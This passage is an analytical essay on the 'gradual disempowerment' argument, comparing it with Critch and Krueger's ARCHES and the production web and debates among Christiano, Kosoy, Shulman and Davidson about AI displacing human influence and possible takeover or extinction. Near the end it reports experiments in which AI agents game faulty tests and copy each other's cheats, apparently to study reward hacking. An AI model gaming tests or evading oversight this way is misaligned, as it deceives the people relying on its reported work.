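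After relative cultural disempowerment, people might enjoy more and better art than any earlier generation, but would have little part in deciding what gets made, admired or remembered. After absolute disempowerment, the culture would harm them. It might absorb them so much that they neglected their health and friendships, or leave them unable to agree on what was happening to them. The second harm makes culture more important to the argument than its modest share of GDP suggests, because people need some common understanding to act together.

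### The state

A state depends on its citizens to pay taxes, work in its offices, serve in its army and, most of the time, obey its laws without being forced. They can withhold this cooperation, as when officials leak a document or work slowly, or soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd. Such resistance is rare, but rulers have to allow for it. Elections and courts provide the explicit alignment, and the need for cooperation gives rulers a reason to respect votes and rulings. Kulveit and colleagues support this with the history of rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and rely little on taxing their citizens.

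AI could supply what the state now gets from people. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages. Software could process claims, draft regulations and watch for crime, and autonomous weapons could replace many soldiers. Someone must still give orders, but a ruler who depends on fifty technicians has fewer people to keep content than one who depends on half a million troops.

Governments would have reasons to hand state functions to AI even if they had no wish to oppress anyone. Voters like short queues and low taxes, and ministers want to catch criminals and terrorists, which AI surveillance may help them do. Rivalry between countries is harder to resist, since a government that insists on human decisions in its army might lose to one that doesn't. In each case a minister can honestly say that refusing would leave citizens worse served or less safe.

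A state could leave its citizens relatively disempowered and still be a pleasant place to live. Benefits would arrive on time and trains would run. Elections would continue, but AI systems would draft laws too long and complex for legislators to follow. In 80,000 Hours' version of the scenario, officials might not understand the systems behind key services well enough to change them successfully. Citizens could still take complaints to a person, but that person would be unable to act on them.

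Absolute disempowerment would mean that citizens lost their freedoms or livelihoods and had no way to get them back. The state could ignore protests because it would not need the protesters' work, and it could prevent them more easily because it could predict them. This resembles a dictatorship, but Kulveit and colleagues also have in mind a state without a dictator, where the highest officials sign what their AI systems prepare and nobody is really in charge.

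### How the three systems affect one another

If only one of the three systems stopped serving people, people could use the other two to repair it. Voters have made parliaments restrict child labour, and campaigners have made smoking unfashionable. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why such repair might fail.

One reason is that influence passes between the systems regardless of whose interests it serves. Money buys lobbyists and advertising, laws decide who may own what, and popular stories affect how people vote and shop. Trade unions and tobacco companies can both use these channels. Kulveit and colleagues describe a cycle in which companies profit from replacing people, then use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion in favour of further replacement, which makes them wealthier still.

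Because these channels are neutral, they can also reinforce human influence. People start with control of the money, the parliaments and most of the stories, so the three systems might keep helping one another serve people. Neutrality means that nothing will automatically correct a drift away from this once it has begun, but it doesn't show that the drift will begin or that early losses will outweigh the influence people still have. The argument has to rely on the pressures to adopt AI for both of those claims.

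Another reason is that protecting people in one system shifts the burden to another. If wages disappear, the state can tax and redistribute, but people then depend on the state. If the state is at risk, an alert public can defend it, but that defense depends on culture. Kulveit noticed people shifting the problem in this way when they discussed the argument, and described the pattern in a companion post, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*. The name comes from a post by TsviBT about proposals for aligning superintelligent AI, in which the hard part always seems to be in a component that nobody is examining at the moment. Kulveit offered this as a personal impression that the co-authors had not formally endorsed, although some of them had noticed similar patterns.

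The charge of shifting the burden is fair against someone who says only that "the government will handle it", but less fair against someone who can explain why the government would remain answerable to citizens without needing their labour. Shifting a burden is a mistake only if whatever takes it on cannot handle it, and people have often used politics successfully to deal with economic harm.

The remaining reason is that similar incentives act on all three systems at once. AI is cheaper, faster and easier to copy than people whether the job is accounting, songwriting or policing, so there may be no part of society in which human influence stays intact while people repair the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that each system has a 20 percent chance of going badly wrong, and that one healthy system would be enough to save the others. The chance of losing all three would be 0.8 percent (0.2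 × 0.2 × 0.2) if the risks were independent, but 20 percent if a single cause decided all three outcomes. The truth presumably lies somewhere in between, but this difference is why the sixth claim is about systems drifting together.

### A worked example: living on state payments

Kulveit and colleagues argue that fixing a problem in one system can weaken people's position in another. Their example is the proposal to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income.

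Consider an imaginary country whose government collects 100 billion a year, before and after AI has taken over most work.

| Billions | Most people work | AI does most work |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly taxes from households | 80 | 10 |
| Yearly taxes from companies | 20 | 90 |
| Yearly payments to households | 30 | 60 |
| Tax lost if households stop working and buying for a month | about 6.7 | about 0.8 |
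| Money saved if the government stops its payments for a month | 2.5 | 5 |

While most people work, a general strike costs the government about 6.7 billion a month in household taxes and also reduces company taxes. A government that stopped its payments would save 2.5 billion but risk such a strike, so it has a financial reason to negotiate.

After AI has taken over most work, if households buy nothing for a month, the government loses less than a billion, and even that money comes out of what it paid them. Stopping the payments would save it 5 billion a month. Citizens now have almost nothing they can withhold to put pressure on the government, but it can put pressure on them by withholding their income. Even if it never does, people who know that their rent depends on the government may hesitate to join a demonstration.

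The companies now have the influence over the state that the citizens lost. They pay 7.5 billion a month in tax, and if they threatened to move abroad, the finance minister would have to listen. Kulveit and colleagues write that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits will have "little incentive to ensure citizens' representation".

Citizens in this country have lost most of their wages, but they receive twice as much from the state as before and may still have the vote. It is unclear whether the vote would be enough to preserve their influence. Pensioners in many democracies already live on state payments and could hardly call an effective strike, yet politicians are afraid to offend them. But those pensioners live among working people who expect to retire themselves, and the police officers and civil servants who would have to carry out an unlawful cut are human too. The example makes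 it hard to believe that redistribution alone would preserve people's influence, but it does not prove that elections would fail.

Giving every citizen shares in AI companies would avoid the monthly payment and is probably the better proposal, but it would shift the burden to the courts and police who enforce shareholders' claims. People would still depend on a state that had little need of them. Someone who lived entirely on shares and lost them would have no wages to fall back on, unlike a worker who is robbed of her savings.

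### What the argument assumes and what it leaves open

Kulveit and colleagues argue that incremental improvements in AI could lead to gradual disempowerment if they go far enough, without a sudden jump in what AI can do. This could happen even if no AI system wants power, deceives its users or conspires with other systems, and even if developers succeed in making AI systems follow their designers' intentions. It differs from the more familiar scenario in which a machine breaks free and seizes control, and a test for scheming AI would not detect it.

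They do rely on progress continuing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of several gradual scenarios, argues that they all assume, openly or tacitly, uninterrupted technological progress. The criticism is partly right. Progress need not be uninterrupted, because a ten-year pause would delay the process Kulveit and colleagues describe without stopping it. But if AI stopped improving while some essential work still needed people, those people would keep their leverage, just as the carpenter keeps a high wage as long as the tenth task is hard to automate.

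Kulveit and colleagues also assume that people will not stop gradual disempowerment once they see it. They argue that people may see it and still fail to act together, because companies will be influencing politics and opinion while AI gives states new power over culture. They propose some ways to slow the process, but say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

The paper's argument from lost influence to extinction is short. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that the loss of influence would be global and permanent, and that keeping billions of people alive and well takes a substantial share of the world's resources. If nobody with power had a reason to set those resources aside, people might eventually not get them. This step has less support than any other part of the argument, and a skeptic could accept everything before it and still expect humanity to survive in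 comfort but without power.

Kulveit and colleagues give no date or probability for gradual disempowerment, and 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely any version of it is. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud, one of the six co-authors, compared humanity to the English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, but still mostly missed out on the new wealth.

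The 2025 paper also has no formal model of disempowerment, so terms such as "influence" and "permanent" stay somewhat loose. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents effective human agency by a number between 0, for no meaningful influence, and 1, for strong influence. A low number describes only the present. Disempowerment is permanent if the number is low and people also have no realistic means of raising it. A country under military occupation, for example, may have very little influence over its future for five years and recover all of it in the sixth.

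The shorthand includes no way to measure the number, and a single figure for all of humanity hides how influence is divided. If one family ran the world, the average person would have no say, but it would be odd to say that humans as a whole had lost control. It also matters whether Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion that people will lose influence applies to everyone or only to most people.

The ICML version keeps the mechanism but changes the emphasis, and is 11 pages long instead of 19. The original title referred to systemic existential risks from incremental AI development, while the new one states that humanity faces existential risk from gradual disempowerment. The title may be firmer because a position paper is supposed to defend a view. The abstract still concludes only that the process "could" lead to an irreversible loss of influence.

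The abstract's wording also changed in two smaller ways. Implicit alignment now ties societal systems to human "preferences" rather than "interests", although people can prefer things that are bad for them, such as the betting firm's products. The abstract also now warns that AI may "amplify existing misalignments", where the original warned that AI might pursue badly chosen incentives more aggressively. The new phrase makes it clearer that Kulveit and colleagues do not regard today's societies as fully aligned with the people who live in them.

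## Is the 2025 argument the earlier one in new words?

Kulveit and colleagues do not claim to be the first to describe a slow loss of human control. Their survey of related work cites ARCHES, and they say that diffusion of responsibility, one of the six categories in Critch and Russell's classification, matches their own concern. They also quote from Critch and Russell's four-step analysis of the production web. Their claimed contribution is to generalise earlier work, most of which asked how a single AI system could fail people, by asking how an economy, a culture or a state could.

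*Gradual Disempowerment* makes at least one mistake about earlier work. It cites Christiano's 2019 essay as an argument against sudden disempowerment, but a reader soon pointed out that the essay also includes a sudden ending. Christiano doubted that a powerful AI system would take its makers by surprise, which leaves room for a sudden takeover by systems already known to be powerful. This mistake makes the earlier literature look more neatly divided into fast and slow scenarios than it was.

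The 2025 paper does generalise earlier work, but it starts from research on a single AI system. Critch and Krueger had already gone beyond the single-system case in 2020, so their work and Critch's later versions of their economic scenario are the better test of whether the 2025 argument is new.

### The texts side by side

| | Critch and Krueger on economic displacement | The production web, as Critch and later Critch and Russell told it | Kulveit and colleagues |
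|---|---|---|---|
| Driving force | Autonomous corporations outcompete human institutions | Competition to produce more and faster | Competition, rivalry between states, convenience and taste |
| Who loses influence, and how | Most people, who have nothing left to trade | Managers, boards and regulators, who cannot follow or stop the companies, and then everyone | People in general, as workers, buyers, taxpayers, voters and carriers of culture |
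| Must AI be misaligned with its user? | No | No, although the goals the companies learn turn out badly for people | No |
| Domains | Economy | Economy, with governments, courts and news as obstacles or tools | Economy, culture and state |
| What counts as catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction | Permanent loss of influence, with or without extinction |
| Remedy | Keep people, and AI systems aligned with them, economically relevant | Give AI systems strong preferences against marginalising people, ease competition, monitor algorithms worldwide | Measures to slow the process, with no known plan for stopping it |

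The texts differ most in what they count as a catastrophe. Critch and Krueger deliberately left out the futures that Bostrom calls "permanent stagnation" and "flawed realization", in which civilisation survives but never matures, or matures into something dismal. They did so partly to avoid a debate about what makes a future bad and partly because few readers would expect the word "existential" to cover such futures. Kulveit and colleagues include them. For these futures to count, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* requires a loss of influence extensive and permanent enough to curtail humanity's future potential. Judging that means deciding which forms of influence matter and whose interests count, so Kulveit and colleagues cannot avoid the debate that Critch and Krueger sidestepped.

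But a wider definition does not by itself make a new argument. ARCHES already describes an economy in which machines do most of the trading and consuming, as a bleak stage on the way to extinction. Kulveit and colleagues could have treated that stage as the end point without explaining anything that Critch and Krueger had left unexplained.

The change does reverse one judgment. Critch and Krueger call an unstoppable AI technology misaligned only if people could not survive it. By that definition, a machine economy that kept eight billion people fed and housed but permanently powerless would not be misaligned, though Kulveit and colleagues would clearly count it as misaligned.

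### The case for calling it a restatement

Critch and Krueger define economic displacement as a situation in which most people have "no power to bid for the continued preservation of the human species". Their definition is about power, and they expect extinction to follow. So disempowerment was part of the scenario from the start.

The earlier argument also contained the mechanism. In the last step of their analysis, Critch and Russell observe that companies in the closed loop would have "no production- or consumption-driven incentive to protect human well-being". Kulveit and colleagues use the term "implicit alignment" for the reverse situation, in which companies have an incentive to protect human well-being because they need people to produce and consume.

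Even opinion and politics had a place in the earlier stories. Critch's 2021 post includes a fast version of the production web, which transforms the economy in about a year. In it, economic power shapes public opinion, which then holds back the state. The story centres on decentralised autonomous organisations, programs that make and carry out contracts without managers. One of them sets up anonymous news sites and publishes true information about companies, chosen to make the companies readier to deal with such programs. Others copy the method, and soon almost everyone is reading news favourable to the new economy. Another program builds free houses, and homeowners receive cars and yachts so that they won't press for regulation. Governments respond more slowly than they would to a pandemic, because the change looks like good fortune.

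Critch and Russell also imagine neighbouring governments that use an AI mediator to negotiate their laws and treaties. The software learns to settle the small disputes that annoy individual officials, while the agreements grow so complex that the governments can no longer manage foreign affairs without it. Trade declines for years, no country can negotiate an end to the decline, and wars become more frequent.

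*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes gradual disempowerment as local, often rational delegations that accumulate and compound. Delegation is the central term of ARCHES, so this description nearly restates the 2025 argument in the older vocabulary. The idea that individually sensible choices can add up to a bad outcome was also around by 2020. Critch quotes a passage from the research group AI Impacts about a man named Bob, who uses AI to build a great business while AI gets the future.

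In any case, having a forerunner is a poor test of whether an argument is a restatement. Critch and Krueger credit Alan Turing with arguing in 1951 that a machine economy could become unstoppable, so by that test their own argument is a restatement too.

### The case for calling it an addition

In the production web, governments fail because the companies are too fast, too opaque or too useful to shut down, so government auditors as fast as the companies might have prevented the catastrophe. In the 2025 argument, a government can keep up with the companies and still stop protecting its citizens, because it no longer needs them. This difference affects which remedies to trust. Critch and Russell want institutions that oversee the world's algorithms on humanity's behalf, but Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to ask what would keep those institutions working for people.

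The story of the AI mediator doesn't close this gap, because its harm comes from a training mistake. The makers rewarded the software for frequent use, which is a bad measure of peace, and better training would remove the harm. In the state that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the software may do exactly what the ministry ordered and still cause harm.

The two arguments also differ on culture. The news sites in Critch's fast story are tools, and some person or program gains from each article, whereas the cultural drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe can happen without anyone pushing it. The researcher Tom Davidson doubted much of their paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) but praised its point about cultural evolution.

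The systems also interact differently. In the fast production web, influence runs one way, from business to opinion to politics. Kulveit and colleagues describe influence running in every direction, and use this to explain why a fix in one system may be undone by another. Critch describes a single process, competition, which the other institutions mostly resist until they give up.

The two arguments differ in how they treat people who delegated nothing. Critch and Russell suggest treating the use of an AI system as a game with at least four players: the system, its creators, its users and some representative of the rest of society. But the outsiders in their account mainly suffer side effects, like a man who breathes his neighbours' exhaust fumes. He can still complain to the council, which still needs his taxes. For Kulveit and colleagues, the harm to bystanders includes losing their means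 of objecting to harm. Suppose a shop replaces its cashier with software in a town where most employers have done the same. The cashier took no part in the decision, and the council now has less reason to answer her letters because it depends less on workers' taxes.

Critch and Krueger did not extend the argument from trade leverage to tax and military leverage. A defender of the restatement view could reply that anyone who understood trade leverage could have quickly worked out the other two, and may be right. The extension is easy to follow once someone has made it, so it deserves less credit, but still some.

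### What the later paper leaves out

ARCHES contains 29 directions for technical research. Critch and Krueger sort most of them by how many people and AI systems take part, and by whether the work serves comprehension, instruction or control. They expected results to carry over from simple cases to complicated ones, and from comprehension to instruction to control. One direction, shareable execution control, concerns how several parties could jointly decide whether a program may run, which is the problem Ana's neighbours have with their boiler. The 2025 paper has no comparable scheme and gives engineers much less guidance on what to build, though it covers why a parliament might stop listening in much more detail than ARCHES does.

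The later paper also does not use the concept of prepotence, which has a fairly definite test of whether everyone alive, acting together, could halt the change. Influence has no such threshold. Prepotence and loss of influence can also occur separately. People might still steer a technology they could no longer stop, and a population could have no say over an AI system that its rulers could switch off.

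### Four test cases

The choice of cases below and the verdicts on them are the author's own. An argument covers a case if it explains why things go wrong there, not if it can only describe the case.

**A government that no longer needs taxpayers.** In a hypothetical country of four million people, the government owns the only AI system. The system runs the mines and ports, earns more from exports than the old taxes brought in, and does most of the work of the ministries and the border guard. Officials understand it, it follows their instructions, and they can turn it off. The government abolishes income tax, a popular move. Ten years later it cancels an election, and citizens can't hurt it by striking, withholding taxes or refusing to serve.

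Kulveit and colleagues explain this case directly. By the standards of ARCHES, the delegation has worked, because one principal understands, instructs and controls one system. The technology is not prepotent, because everyone alive, including officials, could agree to switch it off, and nobody has died. Critch and Krueger predict that outsiders will want a share in controlling any system this powerful, but they don't explain why the outsiders would lack the means to get one.

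Replying to Davidson, Kulveit argued that government AI systems may serve the state rather than the officials who nominally run it. If so, the officials would lose power too, and humanity as a whole could lose it. Kulveit's example was the British customs service, which still collects money in the name of a king who now has little say over how it is used. The older way of counting can miss this kind of loss, because ARCHES lets a well-organised institution count as one principal, and that principal can be counted as satisfied even after every official inside it has become a figurehead.

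Suppose two funds each tell an AI system to sell 10,000 shares whenever the price falls by 2 percent, and each sale pushes the price down by 3 percent. An ordinary dip from $100 to $98 sets off one system, whose sale sets off the other, and after ten sales the price is about $72. Both systems did what their owners told them to do. The earlier writers cover this case well because it involves several principals delegating to several systems. Kulveit and colleagues do not cover it, because the exchange can halt trading and the investors, though poorer, have as much influence as before. The crash could become relevant to their argument if the exchange then handed its supervision to a program because human supervisors were too slow.

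The 2025 argument fits only loosely into diffusion of responsibility, the category its proponents say matches it. Critch and Russell put market crashes in that category, though a crash need not disempower anyone. The taxless government falls outside it, because one identifiable group owns the system and answers for it.

Both arguments cover the production web, but they place the catastrophe at different times. For Critch, it comes when farmland, water and oxygen run out. Kulveit and colleagues could place it years earlier, once people can no longer correct the companies, even if shops are full and pensions generous. Critch better explains how people would die, while Kulveit and colleagues give a stronger account of why voters and public opinion would not prevent the catastrophe.

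ARCHES quotes an example that the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave in 1960. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. ARCHES treats the same mistake, giving a poor instruction and regaining control too late, as one possible cause of human extinction if made with a far more powerful system. The gradual disempowerment argument adds nothing particular to this case, because the owner loses his influence to his creditors, who are also people.

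So if "the earlier argument" means everything in ARCHES, neither argument contains the other. The market crash and the bottle factory fall only under the earlier work, the taxless government only under the later, and the production web under both. But ARCHES is a framework for almost any failure of delegation, so it covers many cases that a narrower argument isn't meant to explain.

The result changes if the comparison is only with economic displacement and the production web. The bottle factory and the market crash are then excluded from both sides, and Kulveit and colleagues cover everything that remains, plus the taxless government. Their word "generalisation" is accurate for this narrower comparison, but they generalise Critch and Krueger's economic scenario as well as the research on single AI systems that they name.

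### How readers have judged its novelty

*Why do we need social singularity?* calls gradual scenarios "a new class" of existential risk scenarios. It groups Kulveit and colleagues with the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who writes about accumulating harms, and with Krook, who expects a "slow and irrevocable decline" of human autonomy. It contrasts these scenarios with sudden takeovers of the kind Bostrom described. The production web would also look new compared with those takeovers, so the contrast doesn't show what the 2025 paper adds to ARCHES.

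Davidson instead compared gradual disempowerment with two other dangers, AI systems that seek power and people who use AI to seize it. Davidson found no version of gradual disempowerment that disempowers everyone rather than most people, does not rely on misaligned AI, and is still about as plausible as those two dangers, and concluded that it is a useful way to think about other risks rather than an important risk of its own kind.

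Davidson then tried to build the strongest version of the argument and became somewhat less dismissive of it. This version imagines about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs. Their systems don't seek power, but they divert more than 99 percent of the value they create to purposes of their own. People use them anyway, because refusing means falling behind, and they adopt beliefs that make this seem acceptable. Davidson called this "a truly distinctive threat model", though still much less likely than the familiar dangers, and compared it to the slow ending in Christiano's essay. So the version that a sceptic found most original was closer to Christiano's work than to Critch's. Davidson also thought that even if a small elite kept its power, the route to that outcome would be new, because economic, political and cultural losses would reinforce one another without anyone in the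 elite trying to seize control.

Another reader disputed the argument's novelty, saying that corporations and bureaucracies were taking power from people long before AI, and that the only new step, removing the last humans from decisions, is an ordinary alignment failure. A co-author replied that the paper accounts for this history, since bureaucracies have so far been limited to what people can think of and are willing to carry out.

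One critic of the 2025 paper raised the same objection that Christiano and Kosoy had raised against the production web, about companies whose software truly serves their owners. The critic was treating the two arguments as one for the purpose of refuting them. Kulveit replied that the objection addressed something slightly different, because most AI systems will work for institutions rather than individuals, and institutions serve people less faithfully than they appear to. If Kulveit is right, an objection could refute the production web argument but not the 2025 one, which would be better evidence that they differ than any comparison of their wording.

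## Would the danger remain if every AI served its own user well?

This dispute began in the comments under Critch's March 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, in which he told the production web story. Some readers thought the companies in that story went wrong only because their software had stopped serving its owners. If so, solving single/single alignment, the familiar problem of aligning one system with one user, would remove the danger. Critics made the same argument against gradual disempowerment in 2025.

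### Which decision does the aligned chief executive get wrong?

Kosoy saw two possible reasons why having many parties might require separate technical work. AI systems that serve different users might leave all of them worse off, as fishing fleets do when they deplete the same sea, and a system that serves several users has to balance their goals. But to Kosoy, the production web didn't seem to depend on either problem, because its management assistants looked misaligned in the ordinary way.

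Christiano looked for the point in the story where an aligned system would do something wrong. The companies in it pursue production, and he asked why any company would do that if its software served its shareholders. He argued that a well-aligned company would also automate everything, join the trading network and produce efficiently. For the danger to arise, the company would eventually have to send resources somewhere its owners did not want, and the story never includes that decision. Christiano also asked why an aligned chief executive would not explain the danger to the board, and why machines that could keep factories supplied with electricity would not put the same effort into securing food and oxygen for their owners.

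Critch's answer centred on "alignment check-ins", meetings at which the board reviews the automated chief executive's decisions and corrects its course. At first the company holds them regularly. But they slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them more and more often. The system may warn that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead because rival boards are doing the same. Every board would like the others to stop, but they cannot reach an agreement, partly because antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on. On this account, the failure is in the bargaining between boards, and the chief executive makes no identifiable mistake.

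Critch also uses "alignment" for a matter of degree, and objected to treating it as something a system either has or lacks. A board can therefore give up a little alignment at a time and approve each small loss.

Christiano was not persuaded, and called a system that keeps its board happy with each decision while drifting away from what the board really wants "a paradigm example of being misaligned". You would not say that someone who takes your belongings and returns them only when you check every day is nearly honest and needs more frequent meetings.

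This disagreement is partly about a word, but another participant pointed out that it also depends on a factual question, which is how much work a check-in takes. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, Critch's description seems fair, because the system is only slightly off course and needs light supervision. If a check-in takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, then the system is badly misaligned and Christiano is right. The participant guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to become much harder as AI improved, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for the market.

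### Two firms that drop their check-ins

Two firms are enough to show how bargaining can fail even with obedient software. Suppose North and South compete in haulage, and each has an AI chief executive that does exactly what its board wants. Each board chooses whether to keep monthly check-ins. The profits below are invented and given in millions a year.

| | South keeps check-ins | South drops check-ins |
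|---|---|---|
| North keeps check-ins | North 10, South 10 | North 6, South 12 |
| North drops check-ins | North 12, South 6 | North 8, South 8 |

If only North drops its check-ins, it answers customers faster and takes some of South's business. If both drop them, neither gains an advantage, and both suffer from mistakes that a check-in would have caught.

North's board asks its AI system what to do. If South keeps its check-ins, North earns 12 million by dropping its own and 10 million by keeping them. If South drops its check-ins, North earns 8 million by dropping its own and 6 million by keeping them. North earns 2 million more by dropping them in both cases, so an honest adviser recommends it, and South's adviser gives the same advice. Both firms then earn 8 million, although each would have earned 10 million if both had kept their check-ins. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.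 More obedient advisers would not help, because both advisers already follow instructions and give good advice.

A binding agreement could get both firms to 10. It would need a penalty of more than 2 million for dropping check-ins, or more than 4 million if a firm expects to be caught only half the time. Inspectors would have to distinguish a real check-in from a meeting where the directors sign whatever the software produces. The agreement would also have to cover any third firm that might enter the market without check-ins.

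Firms that compete year after year might manage without a court. Suppose each firm keeps its check-ins until it sees the other drop them, then drops its own for good. A firm that cheats gains 2 million in the first year and loses 2 million in every later year, so cheating pays only if it values next year's money at less than half of this year's. This arrangement fails if the firms cannot see each other's check-ins. It also fails if one year's lead is enough to drive the other firm out of business, because the cheating firm then avoids the later losses.

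The example leaves one of Christiano's questions unanswered. It explains why boards would supervise their software less than they would like, but the 8 million still belongs to the shareholders. For them to lose the company, the unsupervised software must also stop handing over the money when they ask for it, which is what Christiano means by misalignment. Critch seems right about why people would give such systems so much freedom, and Christiano seems right that misalignment would make that freedom deadly. Carl Shulman, another participant in the 2021 discussion, argued that competition is the main reason poorly aligned systems would get enough freedom to cause a catastrophe, but that reasonably good one-to-one alignment would still remove most of the risk.

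### How expensive is caution?

Christiano also thought that protecting human interests would put an owner at only a small competitive disadvantage. Suppose the average owner reinvests 99 percent of income, while one owner reinvests 95 percent and spends the rest on people. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this owner's share of it would have fallen by about half. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the share of income reinvested, the fall is closer to a third, which helps Christiano's case.

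The argument depends heavily on how much growth a firm loses by keeping people in charge. If a firm that does this grows by 9.9 percent a year while its rivals grow by 10 percent, after 50 years it is about 4 percent smaller than they are, which its owners might hardly notice. If it grows by 8 percent a year, it is about 60 percent smaller after 50 years and about 84 percent smaller after a century. By then it has lost many of its customers and much of its say over the industry's rules.

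It also matters whether safeguards slow a firm's growth once or every year. A firm that stops growing for one year to install safeguards, and then grows by 10 percent a year like its competitors, stays about 9 percent smaller and falls no further behind. So someone who expects engineers to solve alignment once has much less reason to worry about competition than someone who expects supervision to slow firms every year.

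Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but expected the advantage of ignoring human values to be larger early on. In Critch's illustration, two cultures, A and B, both want to preserve human values. A faction inside A comes to prefer efficient business to those values, and it rises so subtly that the leaders of A and B never meet to stop it. The faction makes A more productive, and A begins to threaten B. By then A's leaders can no longer suppress the faction, so B lets a similar one develop. The gains accumulate in steps too small to make regulators act.

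Shulman thought governments would act to prevent a catastrophe. In 2021 the United States and its main allies produced more than $40 trillion of the world's $130 trillion annual output, and China produced more than $14 trillion. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much weaker than avoiding their own extinction. If each had an honest AI adviser, the advisers would warn them of a coming catastrophe, and the powers are few enough to reach a bargain and strong enough to enforce it. Shulman allowed that this could change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before those powers acted. He also thought the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with good advice, but probably wouldn't.

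Critch was less confident. He put the chance that two or more cultures would race each other into involuntary extinction this century at 10 percent or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single AI power at no more than about 3 percent.

One participant described to Shulman a scenario in which governments hand military decisions to AI systems that sincerely try to help but are less competent in war than everyone believes. The systems recommend threats that trigger automatically, and honestly tell their governments that this is safe. A crisis sets off the threats, and the war moves too fast for anyone to intervene. Shulman found it implausible that governments would irreversibly delegate so much to systems so bad at forecasting the result. The reply was that a system which does well in many fields can easily persuade people it does well in all of them.

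The story is a useful correction because "serving its user well" covers both wanting to help and being able to. An AI system might run a company very well and still judge poorly where a whole society is heading, since it can learn from the company's profits every quarter, but a society may lose its influence only once.

### Nearly aligned, a million times over

Critch's case for treating alignment as a matter of degree relies partly on the 2020 calculation, which Critch repeated to Christiano. If an operation is 99.99 percent safe each time, it will almost certainly fail at least once in a million tries. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that failures are independent.

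Many operations by the same AI system will not be independent in this way. Suppose the million operations consist of 1,000 kinds of situation, and a system that handles one kind safely once will always handle it safely. There are then only 1,000 independent trials, and the chance of no failure is about 90 percent. With 10,000 kinds, it is about 37 percent. If all million operations succeed or fail together, it is 99.99 percent. So the same reliability per operation can mean near-certain disaster or near-certain safety, depending on how the failures are related.

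This only partly helps Christiano's side. Copies of a program that share a weakness will rarely fail, but when they do, they will fail together, leaving few working copies to report the problem.

Agents can also lead one another into failure. Vaid (2026) showed this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. The agents worked on programming problems that each included a faulty test, which no correct program could pass. They were instructed not to write code aimed at passing the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly. Vaid counted writing such code as cheating.

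Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, and an automatic check labelled any code that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which explained that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

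Some agents still cheated after seeing that another agent's cheat had been rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then read the record cheated as well. The timing of a warning mattered more than rejection. When an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test in the team chat, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, while 82 percent copied one the system had already accepted.

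Vaid also planted one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over the next three rounds when the honest agents kept quiet, but reached only 12 percent when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for other agents. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends on the task.

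Contagion changes how many failures follow the first one, but not the chance that a first failure occurs, which is what Critch calculates. The number of failures matters most for harms that people can repair as long as they are rare.

Vaid's experiments show that an agent which behaves well alone may behave badly in a group, so a company that tests its AI systems one at a time could overestimate how well they will serve their users. The experiments do not show loyal systems causing harm together, because the agents broke an explicit rule. One result supports Christiano's remedy. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. If better training of single models can reliably produce this behavior, much of the group problem disappears. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another team's finding that an earlier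 Claude model copied such cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

### Atomic and social alignment

Before the exchange on the production web, Kosoy proposed the terms "atomic alignment" and "social alignment" in a comment on Critch's 2020 post. Atomic alignment is the ability to align one AI system with one user, and social alignment is the ability to align all AI systems together with society as a whole. If atomic alignment falls behind what AI can do, powerful systems serve nobody. If atomic alignment keeps up but social alignment does not, a small minority may gain absolute power and abuse it, or factions may go to war. If both keep up, everyone benefits.

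Critch's goal was for AI systems to fit into society and not merely serve their users. He argued that giving everyone a loyal and powerful assistant "turns up the volume" on everybody's aims, which by default might make society less stable. He wanted outsiders to be able to see from a system's structure that it is beneficial and fair, so that people would have less reason to fight over it.

North and South have atomic alignment but lack social alignment. Kosoy thought atomic alignment might eventually produce social alignment, because people could ask their loyal AI systems to design systems that cooperate better. Even uncooperative systems would have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they saw some chance that others would do the same. Kosoy called it plausible that solving single/single alignment would be enough for cooperation, though more research was needed to be sure.

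Kosoy was less optimistic about a world with many powerful AI systems but far fewer of them than people. In a free market, Kosoy expected companies and governments to use their capital to gain power until the rest of the population became irrelevant, unless regulation required shared access to AI. Kosoy was one of the critics who thought the production web was a story about misaligned software, but also thought that well-aligned software could leave most people without influence. The two claims are consistent because the software's owners would still be in control.

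### The argument returns in 2025

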